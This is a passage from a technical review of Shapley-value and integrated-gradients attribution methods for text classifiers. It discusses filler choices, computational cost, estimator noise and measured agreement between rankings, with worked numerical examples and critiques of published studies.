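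The supplement also shows how the training changed the effect of removing words from film reviews. For short texts, Hase and colleagues could test every possible choice of words to find the removal that lowered the model's confidence most. The average drop was 56.3 points for ordinary models and 49.3 points for models trained with hidden words. They also searched for the words that best preserved the verdict when everything else was hidden. With only those words visible, ordinary models were 0.9 points more confident than with the whole review, while the specially trained models were 2.7 points less confident. These results fit the suspicion that ordinary models respond to gaps partly because gaps are unfamiliar, but they don't prove it, since the two groups of models may also have learned to use different words.

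The remedy suits developers who can retrain a classifier before they deploy it, but not auditors of a finished classifier, because retraining would produce a different model from the one they need to explain.

### Weighting the replacement words

Filling in absent words with samples from a language model avoids unfamiliar tokens, but the sampled words also affect the classifier's output. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. One step in scoring "plot" keeps "is fun but" and lets the language model supply the last word, as well as the first word when "plot" is absent. The probability of "negative" is 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief", so "plot" appears to lower it by 0.48. But that difference depends on "practice" as much as on "plot", and the ranking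 that Lu treats as correct places "plot" second among the words that support the negative label.

Random words from other texts have the same problem and are less fluent. They turned "most new movies have a bright sheen" into "most new movies have an extraordinary bore". The language model didn't always do better. Even after extra training on the task's texts, it produced "most new movies have gone the back".

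Lu concludes that a replacement word should carry no information about the class, so that each class is as probable given the word as it is overall. Searching for such words is slow, so Lu instead gives each sampled word a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the normalised entropy of the classifier's prediction given that word. The weight is 1 when the classifier finds all classes equally probable and near 0 when it is almost certain of one.

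Lu tested the weights with BERT and RoBERTa on five datasets covering sentiment, inference between sentences, the intent of requests, and topics. For BERT, the weighted version beat the unweighted one on every dataset, whether the replacements were random words or language model samples. Random words did better than language model samples on the two sentiment datasets and on inference, so fluent replacements were not reliably better. The tests replaced the top-ranked words with [PAD], so their results also depend on the choice of filler.

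The published procedure does not compute a true weighted average, because it multiplies the score of the text without the word by the weight but never divides by the total of the weights. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 both with a word and with its replacement, and the replacement has a weight of 0.5. The procedure records a contribution of 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.8) = +0.4, although the swap did not change the probability. The attributions therefore no longer add up to the correct total. The error can also change the ranking of the words, because it varies with the sampled words and with the score of the remaining text, whereas a change in the empty score affects every word equally.

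A simple formula in Lu's appendix is also meant to show that both kinds of sampling mislead. The formula adds two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. Both methods correctly give the two features equal credit for every input that can occur. The scores are unequal only when the features differ, which has a probability of zero. The example with "plot" and "practice" is better evidence that replacement words matter.

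### Whether blended vectors escape the objection

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to Shapley values in 2017, but it also applies to IG on text. IG's path starts at a text made entirely of fillers and continues through blends of fillers and words that no tokenizer can produce. Only the points near the end of the path resemble a real sentence, and the earlier ones can determine the sign of an attribution. In the original example, the last quarter of the path contributes −0.15 to the score of "watching" and the first three quarters contribute +0.65. The published score of +0.5 is therefore positive only because of inputs in which every word is at less than 75% strength.

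Integrated gradients paths that pass near real words keep each vector closer to a real word's embedding, but the resulting sentence is still made of unusual vectors. Training the classifier on masked texts doesn't expose it to these blends of word and baseline vectors either.

That training fits Shapley values much better. If the players join in a random order and the analyst stops after a random number of them, every coalition size is equally likely, and all coalitions of the same size are equally likely. Steerling-8B's training produces exactly this distribution of partial texts within a block, since it draws one masking rate from 0 to 1 and applies it to each token independently. For a classifier trained this way, a Shapley calculation with [MASK] would use only the kinds of input the model was trained on, while nearly all of IG's path with the same [MASK] would still lie between those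 inputs.

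## Computing cost and estimation error

Exact Shapley values require a classifier score for every coalition of tokens. "Not worth watching" has eight coalitions, and a sentence of 30 tokens has $2^{30}$, or 1,073,741,824. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) used BERT to score 8,000 partial texts from pairs of short sentences in 89 seconds. At that rate, exact values for one 30-token sentence would take about four and a half months.

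Analysts therefore estimate the values, reduce the number of players, or use integrated gradients (IG):

| Method | Work for a 30-token sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for tokens | 1,073,741,824 classifier runs |
| One sampled order of the tokens | 31 runs |
| KernelSHAP with the default setting | 2,108 runs |
| Exact Shapley values for six phrases | 64 runs |
| IG with 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |

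For a 30-token text, estimating Shapley values from one sampled token order takes 31 runs of the classifier, one on the empty text and one after each token is added. The empty and full texts are the same in every order, so storing their scores reduces each later order to 29 runs. Each step of integrated gradients (IG) takes a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient. If the two passes take about the same time, 50-step IG takes about as long as three sampled orders.

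The SHAP library's documentation gives KernelSHAP's default number of samples as twice the number of features plus 2,048. Zafar and colleagues print this rule in one passage as $2^{|t|} + 2048$ for a text of $|t|$ tokens, which exceeds the number of possible coalitions, but their experiments use the correct version. The figure of 2,108 assumes a single filler. If the analyst fills the gaps from 100 background texts, the software averages over all of them and the number of runs rises to 210,800.

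With six phrases as players, the Shapley values can be calculated exactly. The R package *kernelshap* does this by default for up to eight features. The resulting phrase scores can differ from the sums of the token scores because they treat each phrase as a single player.

### When exact values are out of reach

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid this growth for neural networks in general. The proof starts from a voting problem in which each voter holds a number of votes and a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. A voter whose votes never change the outcome is called a dummy. For example, if the quota is 8 and three voters hold 4, 4 and 1 votes, the voter with 1 vote is a dummy. Checking whether a voter is a dummy is co-NP-complete. No known method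 solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the number of voters, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Marzouk and colleagues build a small network that computes the outcome of the vote, with one input per voter. Adding a supporter can never defeat a motion, so no marginal contribution is negative. A voter's Shapley value is therefore zero only if the voter is a dummy, meaning that their vote never changes the outcome. A fast way to compute exact Shapley values for such networks would therefore also solve the voting problem.

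The proof covers feed-forward networks with sigmoid units and recurrent networks with ReLU units, and it holds even for a fixed filler, the simplest value function. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, but their feed-forward layers can compute similar votes, so they seem unlikely to be an exception. The result concerns the hardest cases, so computing the scores for a particular sentiment classifier could be easier.

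Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, sums of regression trees and weighted automata, which read a text symbol by symbol and multiply by a matrix at each step. This holds for a fixed filler and for random fillers. With conditional expectations, the problem becomes NP-hard even for a single decision tree and a finite dataset, so the choice of value function affects computing time as well as the scores.

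In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) found exact Shapley values for some networks without scoring every coalition. Their method computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's output for a set of coalitions at once. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the set into coalitions with and without a chosen feature, and bounds each half.

For "not", the marginal contribution is between −9 and −1 in every coalition, so its Shapley value is in that range too. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain "worth" narrows the range. The contribution is always −1 without "worth" and between −9 and −3 with it. Each group has a total Shapley weight of 1/2, so the value is between −5 and −2. Splitting the second group by whether the coalitions contain "watching" gives exactly −4. The starting bounds for a real network would be wider, because the method has to derive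 them from the network's weights.

On tabular data, Boetius and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, while the usual enumeration ran out of memory above $2^{20}$. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which has as many coalitions as a 30-token sentence, their method narrowed every value to within 1% of the network's output in 322 seconds but did not reach exact values within ten minutes. The number of features is a poor guide to the difficulty. An image divided into 64 squares took only 34 seconds because many coalitions had the same score, while the method failed on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. None of these tests used text, and the networks were much smaller than transformers.

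### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling is Shapley's thought experiment with only some of the orders:

- Put the words in a random order.
- Score the empty text, then restore the words one at a time, each in its usual position, and record how much each one changes the score.
- Repeat with new random orders and average the changes for each word.

For "not", the changes in the six possible orders are −1, −1, −3, −1, −9 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 3.6. With 100 sampled orders, the standard error is 3.6 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.36, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between −4.36 and −3.64. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

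An error of this size rarely moves "not" out of first place, but it can easily reorder words with close scores. "Worth" and "watching" both have a true value of 0, so which one ranks higher in a sample is random. The difference between their contributions has a standard deviation of 3.2 across orders. If the difference between two words in a longer text varies by the same amount, and their true values are 0.2 apart, a sample of 100 orders ranks them wrongly about a quarter of the time. The sample needs about 1,030 orders for the gap to be twice its standard error, which means roughly 30,000 classifier runs for 30 tokens.

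Pairing each order with its reverse reduces the noise without requiring more model evaluations. A word that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so each pair includes its contribution with few other words present and with many. For "not", the three possible pairs average −5, −5 and −2, which are much closer together than the contributions from single orders. Fifty pairs give a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.36 for 100 independent orders.

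### KernelSHAP's weighted regression

KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders and fits Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression to their scores. The weight of a coalition is

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The algorithm has three steps:

- Score the empty text and the full text.
- Draw other coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$, and score them.
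- Find the attributions whose sums come closest to these scores by least squares, while requiring all attributions to add up to $v(N)$.

The weights favour texts that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With 30 words, the 30 coalitions of a single word have a combined weight of 1, while the 155 million coalitions of 15 words have a combined weight of 0.13. Each score helps estimate the values for all the words, whereas a step in a sampled order helps estimate the value for only one. For larger games, *kernelshap* reduces the noise by combining exact calculations with paired sampling, in which each sampled coalition is evaluated along with its complement.

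Since version 0.47.0 of the SHAP library, KernelSHAP by default selects ten features and fits only those, which can change a ranking without any warning. In a 30-token sentence, at least 20 tokens then receive a score of zero, and the others share the whole total. A zero can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the word, that the word's contributions cancel, or that the word was not among the ten selected. Getting a complete ranking requires changing this setting.

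### Two runs, two rankings

Yang and colleagues measured how much sampling noise affects explanations of real classifiers. They explained BERT's predictions on 500 texts from each of two datasets, Yelp-Polarity (reviews) and MNLI (pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether one follows from the other), replacing absent tokens with [PAD]. They repeated each explanation with five random seeds and compared the resulting token rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

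| Estimate | Correlation, Yelp | Shared words in top 5, Yelp | Seconds per text, Yelp | Correlation, MNLI | Shared words in top 5, MNLI | Seconds per text, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 89 |
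| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 128 |

Two KernelSHAP explanations of the same Yelp prediction share only about one of their five most important words when each uses 200 coalitions, and half when each uses 2,000, which is close to the default. Yang and colleagues call permutation sampling with 25 orders the most stable estimator. This holds for the full ranking on Yelp, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions gives more consistent top five words in both datasets and takes less time. Papers often describe both methods by their number of "samples", which is misleading because one sampled order requires a classifier run for every token.

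A small average difference between runs can hide this instability. With only 25 coalitions, KernelSHAP's mean squared difference between runs on Yelp rounded to 0.00, but the correlation between the rankings was 0.04. When most scores are close to zero, small differences can change the word rankings.

Scores are less stable for longer texts, and the drop is already noticeable at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suspect that longer texts contain more phrases that matter, so a sample is more likely to miss some of them. A simpler reason is that the regression has one unknown per token, so 200 coalitions are barely enough for a 150-token text.

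KernelSHAP's results are more consistent between runs when the units are longer. Zafar and colleagues explained each text ten times and compared the top 25% of features between runs. For trained models, the typical overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher with sentences as players than with tokens. Part of this advantage arises because a text of up to 11 sentences has at most 2,048 coalitions, and KernelSHAP can score all of them at its default setting, which leaves no sampling noise. When they instead added up sampled token scores to get sentence scores, the sentence results often varied more than the token results. An analyst who wants stable phrase scores should therefore make the phrases players before sampling.

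### Estimators that use word order

L-Shapley and C-Shapley, both from 2018, assume that a word interacts mainly with its neighbours. L-Shapley calculates a word's exact Shapley value within a small window around it and treats everything outside the window as absent. C-Shapley uses the same window but includes only coalitions of consecutive words, each with a weight that depends on its length.

With a window of two words on each side, L-Shapley needs at most 32 classifier runs per word, or 960 for a 30-token sentence. C-Shapley needs at most 18 per word, because nine contiguous spans in the window include the word and the classifier scores each span with and without it. For both methods, the total number of runs grows linearly with the length of the text instead of doubling with each added token.

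With a window of one word on each side, L-Shapley scores "not" in "not worth watching" at −2, the average of its contributions alone (−1) and after "worth" (−3). It scores "watching" at +2, the average of 0 alone and +4 after "worth". "Worth" gets its exact value of 0 because its window includes both other words. The three scores add up to 0 instead of −4, and "watching" looks like praise because its window leaves out "not". A window of two words on each side gives the exact values.

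C-Shapley leaves out coalitions with gaps, such as "not" and "watching" without "worth". Leaving them out is harmless when the words on either side of a gap don't interact, as in the example. But if several words separate "not" from the words it negates, neither method can detect the reversal with a short window. More classifier runs reduce sampling noise, but they reduce this error only if the window also grows.

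### Predicting the scores

Amortized estimation moves most of the computation to a training phase. Yang and colleagues first computed Shapley values for many texts, using 25 sampled orders for each. They then trained a second BERT model to predict these values for every token in a text. This second model explains a new text in a single pass, without running the classifier.

This takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions. The table shows how closely each estimate's ranking matches the values from 25 sampled orders:

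| Estimate | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Amortized model | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders, new seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The reference values are estimates, so the last row is a more realistic maximum than 1. The amortized model is clearly more accurate than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, but only about as accurate as two or three sampled orders. For a 30-token sentence, three orders take fewer than 100 classifier runs, which may be practical for someone with only a few texts to explain.

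Yang and colleagues report good results with about 5,000 training texts, which would take around 255 hours to process on one graphics processor at 184 seconds each. Compared with KernelSHAP at 2,000 coalitions, the model saves time overall only after about 27,500 explanations. Every new classifier needs its own training data, although the model transfers to some extent between kinds of text. After training on Yelp, it reached a correlation of about 0.50 on SST-2 film reviews, while KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions reached 0.46 and took more than 90 times as long.

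A trained amortized model always gives the same scores for the same text. But retraining it from a different random start changes the scores, and users can't see this variation. The rankings from two models trained on the same data correlated at only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI.

Yang and colleagues also use the predicted scores as a starting point for a few sampled orders. With three orders, this raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.60 to 0.69. The published algorithm adds the prediction to the contributions from $m$ orders and divides by $m$, although the sum contains $m+1$ estimates. If the prediction for "not" is −4 and two sampled orders also average −4, the result is −6 instead of −4. Dividing by $m+1$ would correct the scores without changing the ranking.

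### Newer estimators and cheaper runs

Recent work has also improved the sampling. LeverageSHAP, from 2025, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but gives all coalition sizes the same chance of selection. Boetius and colleagues tested it against their exact Shapley values on larger tabular problems than earlier comparisons could use, and its errors were smaller than KernelSHAP's. TreeMSR, another estimator from 2025, first fits decision trees to the sampled scores. Its accuracy varied widely between datasets when the model being explained was a neural network, which tests on tree-based models had not shown. These results are a reason to try LeverageSHAP on text, but text classifiers may favour a different method.

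SPEX and ProxySPEX offer another way to estimate Shapley values for language models. They search for a sparse set of interaction terms, and a word's Shapley value is estimated by adding up its shares of the terms they find.

TextGenSHAP, the hierarchical method of Enouen and colleagues, also reduces the memory each run needs. It uses Flash Attention, a way of computing attention whose memory use grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. This let them process up to 20,000 tokens on one graphics processor. A classifier can also use Flash Attention for long documents, but TextGenSHAP's check for repeated answers doesn't help, because a classifier doesn't generate answers token by token.

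### Step error in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time for the same model, text and filler. Its error comes from replacing the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into $m$ equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each:

$$A_k \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_k}\left(\tfrac{j}{m}, \dots, \tfrac{j}{m}\right)$$

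For "not worth watching", the invented network's score on the diagonal is $2t^2 - 6t^4$, so its slope is $4t - 24t^3$. The slope falls from 0 at the empty text to −20 at the full sentence. Taking gradients at the end of each step includes the steepest point and leaves out the flat start, which makes the total too negative. Taking them in the middle of each step avoids most of this bias:

| Where the gradients are taken | not | worth | watching | Total |
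|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | −3.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −4 |
| Ends of 10 steps | −3.92 | −1.53 | +0.39 | −5.06 |
| Ends of 50 steps | −3.58 | −1.10 | +0.48 | −4.20 |
| Middles of 10 steps | −3.49 | −0.99 | +0.51 | −3.97 |
| One point, at $t = 0.65$ | −3.95 | −1.00 | +0.95 | −3.99 |

Evaluating the gradient at ten midpoints is more accurate here than evaluating it at 50 endpoints. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error with endpoints and quarters it with midpoints. The advantage of midpoints is less consistent in a ReLU network because its gradient can jump along the path.

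Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the total roughly satisfies completeness. With ten endpoints, the total is −5.06 instead of −4, so this check catches the error. It can also expose programming mistakes, such as using one filler for the path and another for the baseline score, or comparing attributions of a probability with a difference in logits.

But a correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores for the individual words. The last row of the table uses a single gradient, 65% of the way along the path, and gives "watching" +0.95, almost twice its true score. The total is still off by less than 1%, because an error of the opposite sign for "not" cancels the excess. A program that swapped the scores of two words would also pass the check. A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether any word's score or rank changes.

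The completeness check can't detect noise in sampled Shapley values, because the contributions in every sampled order add up to the exact total. KernelSHAP's regression requires the same sum. An estimate from a single order therefore passes the check even if it gives "not" a score of −1 or −9 instead of −4. Comparing runs with different random seeds shows how noisy the scores are and which parts of the ranking are reliable.

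## Measured agreement between the two rankings

On real classifiers, measured agreement between Shapley values and integrated gradients (IG) ranges from almost perfect to none at all, partly because researchers measure agreement in different ways. Any comparison that uses estimated Shapley values is also affected by sampling noise, since two KernelSHAP runs can rank the words of one text differently. Often the two methods also use different fillers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between their formulas.

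### Three measures and one sarcastic review

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of words at a time. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same word higher and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties among $n$ words,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A tau of 0.2 means the methods order 60% of the pairs the same way. When there are ties, the tau-b variant replaces the denominator with $\sqrt{U_1 U_2}$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the numbers of untied pairs in each ranking.

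Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked words that two methods have in common. If they share three of their top five words, the overlap is 60%. Sign agreement is the share of words that both methods score as supporting the class or both score as opposing it, regardless of rank.

Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, present a software package of that name for comparing explanations. One of their examples is the review "Great movie for a great nap!", to which a sentiment model gives a 92% probability of being positive. These are two of the package's explanations for the positive class:

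| Token | Partition SHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| nap | −0.00 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | −0.10 |

Partition SHAP is the package's name for PartitionExplainer, so its scores are Owen values. The measures give very different verdicts on these rounded scores:

| Measure | Words ranked by signed score | Words ranked by absolute size |
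|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-b | +0.68 | −0.68 |
| Overlap of the top 3 | 2 of 3 | at most 1 of 3 |
| Same sign | at most 1 of 7 | at most 1 of 7 |

Both methods rank the two "greats" highest and "nap" lowest by signed score, but by absolute score "nap" becomes the most important word for integrated gradients. A reader who sees the scores as colours would find the two explanations almost completely opposed.

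The absolute IG scores add up to 1, so the software apparently rescaled them, though it kept their signs. By completeness, a negative total means the model's positive score was higher for the baseline than for the review. The signs therefore depend heavily on the baseline, but the order still shows that the two "greats" lowered the score least. An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless its author says whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores.

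### Rank correlations on five tasks

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, partly because their rankings correlate only weakly with those from gradients and leave-one-out. Other researchers then cited higher correlations as evidence for their own methods. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such correlations can serve as a standard for judging explanation methods.

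Neely and colleagues compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and attention on 500 test texts from each of five datasets. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews. The other three contain pairs of texts. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences are related, and in Quora, it judges whether two questions have the same meaning. The models were DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. They trained three copies of each model with different random seeds.

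Grad-SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the text, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Neither scores texts with words missing, so the study doesn't estimate Shapley values directly from coalitions. LIME is the closest method to a direct estimate because it scores masked texts, but it doesn't use the Shapley weights.

The table shows the mean tau between IG and three of the methods:

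| Dataset | Deep-SHAP, BiLSTM | Deep-SHAP, DistilBERT | LIME, BiLSTM | LIME, DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP, BiLSTM | Grad-SHAP, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| IMDb | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| MultiNLI | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

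On SST-2, Deep-SHAP and IG give nearly the same ranking for the BiLSTM but almost unrelated rankings for DistilBERT. Across all tasks and pairs of methods other than attention, the mean tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These means leave out IG with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP because the methods in each pair share most of their algorithm. Attention agreed poorly with the other methods on both models, with means of 0.18 and 0.17.

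The Grad-SHAP columns suggest that numerical error accounts for some of the disagreement. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. With that single baseline, Grad-SHAP should approach IG as it samples more points, but its tau with IG on DistilBERT was only 0.39 to 0.55. If two calculations of nearly the same quantity differ this much, differences between the formulas can't fully explain the low tau values for the other pairs.

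Two SHAP methods can also produce very different rankings. On DistilBERT, the mean tau between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP was 0.09, while the mean tau between Grad-SHAP and IG was 0.48. The ranking is therefore largely undetermined when a report identifies its method only as "SHAP".

On the BiLSTM, agreement is lower for pairs of texts (0.23) than for single texts (0.42). On DistilBERT, this difference is absent or slightly reversed, as the published means imply about 0.15 for pairs and 0.12 for single texts. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is lower for pairs, based on means across both models of 0.19 for pairs and 0.27 for single texts. These means include attention.

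### What a low tau can hide

Neely and colleagues argue that rank correlation is a poor way to grade explanations. Grading a method by its correlation with another assumes that one ideal ranking exists and that a better method always comes closer to it. But a ranking describes only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings could be equally faithful. When two words make a pair of sentences contradictory, there may be no reason to rank either word above the other. Without a known correct ranking, tau measures only how similar two rankings are.

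Tau also gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs that hardly matter. Suppose two methods agree completely on the top five words of a 100-word review and order the other 95 at random. The review has 4,950 pairs, and 485 of them involve at least one of the top five words. The methods agree on those 485, while agreements and disagreements among the rest cancel on average. Tau is therefore about 0.10, even though a user who sees only the top five words highlighted would find the explanations identical.

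The low figures for IMDb, whose reviews had up to 240 tokens in this study, are therefore compatible with good agreement on the words that matter most. This explanation doesn't work for short texts. If two methods agreed on the top four words of a 20-word sentence and ordered the rest at random, tau would be about 0.37, far above the 0.04 for IG and Deep-SHAP on SST-2.

Low agreement can't show that either method is wrong, but it matters to anyone who plans to show users only one of the rankings. This doesn't settle whether high agreement is evidence of faithfulness.

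### Which row is integrated gradients?

The ferret package has two rows with similar names, "Integrated Gradient" and "Integrated Gradient (x Input)". The second is ordinary IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the input minus the baseline, and the first is the average gradient alone. In ferret's source code, the "(x Input)" suffix appears when the option multiply_by_inputs is on. The package passes this option to Captum, a library of attribution methods, which does the multiplication only when the option is on.

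The row marked "(x Input)" is therefore IG as defined by Sundararajan and colleagues, and the table for the "nap" review uses that row. The other row leaves out the difference between the input and its baseline, so it doesn't satisfy completeness and can have the opposite sign from IG. For example, a word's embedding might have two components with average slopes of +3 and −1, and differ from its baseline by −0.2 and +0.1 in them. IG gives −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, while the sum of the average slopes is +2.

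The published scores for the "nap" review fit this reading. The software's baseline replaces the words with padding but keeps the special tokens at the start and end. Those tokens don't differ from the baseline, so IG must give them zero and divide all the attribution among the words. The absolute scores of the seven tokens add up to 1.00 in the row marked "(x Input)" but to 0.35 in the other row, where the special tokens evidently receive the rest.

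This matters for two studies of agreement that used ferret, because their harshest results concern the row without the factor.

### Punctuation, stop words and determiners

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) asked whether methods disagree because they prefer different kinds of words. They fine-tuned DistilBERT ten times on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators had marked the words that explain the correct label. They chose the model whose attributions differed least from those of the others, which had an F1 score of 0.89.

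The study compared six methods: Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, the average gradient along IG's path, and full IG. For each text, it used the four tokens that each method scored highest, because annotators had marked four on average.

The average gradient, full IG and the gradient multiplied by the input chose more punctuation than the other methods, about one in ten of the tokens they selected. Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model relies on punctuation, since almost every sentence in the data ends with a full stop. They suggest that these methods may locate an important signal roughly but miss the exact word. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by removing the full stops and checking whether the model's output changes.

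Their statistical tests showed no significant difference between Partition SHAP and full IG in how often they selected stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"), punctuation or particular parts of speech. These tests greatly understate the evidence, because the published test values match samples of only 100 words per method, while each method selected about 39,000 tokens, four from each of some 9,800 texts. Stop words make up 34% of the tokens selected by full IG and 21% of those selected by Partition SHAP, and punctuation makes up 10% and 3%. With samples this large, such differences are very unlikely to be chance, so full IG does seem to select stop words and punctuation more often than Partition SHAP does.

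Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases made of a determiner, such as "the" or "a", and a noun. In each phrase, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Partition SHAP and LIME had all selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of the phrases, and in about half of those cases the gradient multiplied by the input selected the determiner. Both gradient methods usually selected only one of the two words, so they often selected different words from the same phrase. This comparison shows how such disagreement arises, but neither gradient method is IG.

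### Does agreement improve on phrases?

Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on spans, short phrases that a parser identifies, such as "the ships" or "are unloading". A method counts as selecting a span if it selects at least one of the span's tokens. The texts averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 spans, with each punctuation mark counted as its own span.

The measure is agreement@k, which Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, had introduced the year before. With two methods, a token counts as 1 if both select it and as 0.5 if only one does, and the score is the average over all tokens that at least one method selects. If $q$ is the top-k overlap, this equals

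$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

The scale therefore starts at 0.5, when the methods share nothing, and an overlap of one half gives only 0.67.

The 2024 comparison replaced a fixed $k$ with "dynamic k", which selects every token that scores above the text's average and above both its neighbours. Agreement averaged over all pairs of methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on spans, while random selections gave 0.54 and 0.57. Kamp and colleagues concluded that methods agree more on spans, because agreement exceeded chance by 0.12 on spans and 0.07 on tokens.

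The random selections, however, contained only as many items as a fixed $k$ of 4 would give. Dynamic k selected more, from 4.5 tokens per text for Partition SHAP to 7.3 for the average gradient, and larger selections overlap more by chance. A second check in the same paper avoids this problem by comparing each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, using the same rule to select tokens:

| Unit | Mean agreement between methods | Random selections for $k = 4$ | Shuffled scores, average of the six methods |
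|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Spans | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The two methods agree more than shuffled scores do, by about 0.03 for both tokens and spans. Their selections overlap more on spans than on tokens, but nearly all of that difference is due to chance, because a text has fewer spans than tokens and two selections are therefore more likely to include the same ones.

For full IG, the paper's tables give a range over its pairings with the other five methods. They also include a stricter version of dynamic k that uses the average of the positive scores as its threshold:

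| Threshold for selection | Unit | Full IG with the other methods | Full IG with its own shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | Tokens | 0.58–0.64 | 0.58 |
| Average of all scores | Spans | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average of positive scores | Tokens | 0.57–0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average of positive scores | Spans | 0.61–0.69 | 0.61 |

The agreement between Partition SHAP and full IG lies within these ranges. In the first row, it corresponds to an overlap of roughly 28% to 44%, compared with about 28% from shuffling alone. The two methods therefore select the same tokens at best modestly more often than chance.

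With the first threshold, the average gradient agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores, both on tokens (0.58–0.59 against 0.60) and on spans (0.66–0.68 against 0.69). Kamp and colleagues call "Integrated Gradient" unreliable on this evidence, but that verdict applies to the average gradient, which omits the factor. Full IG never agreed less with another method than with its own shuffled scores.

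Selecting spans in this way also differs from scoring phrases, because the methods still score individual tokens and the parser groups them only afterwards. If one method selected "worth" in "not worth watching" and another selected "watching", they would count as agreeing on the span "worth watching", even though the phrase has a Shapley value of +1 as a single player and an IG score of −0.5. The span results therefore don't show whether Shapley values and IG would agree more if phrases were the players.

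### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Two random rankings of $n$ tokens share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average. For a text of 24 tokens, the expected overlap is 17% at $k = 4$ and 50% at $k = 12$. At $k = 24$, any two rankings overlap 100% because the top $k$ includes every token. With $k$ fixed at 4, the expected overlap is 50% in a sentence of eight tokens and 10% in one of 40.

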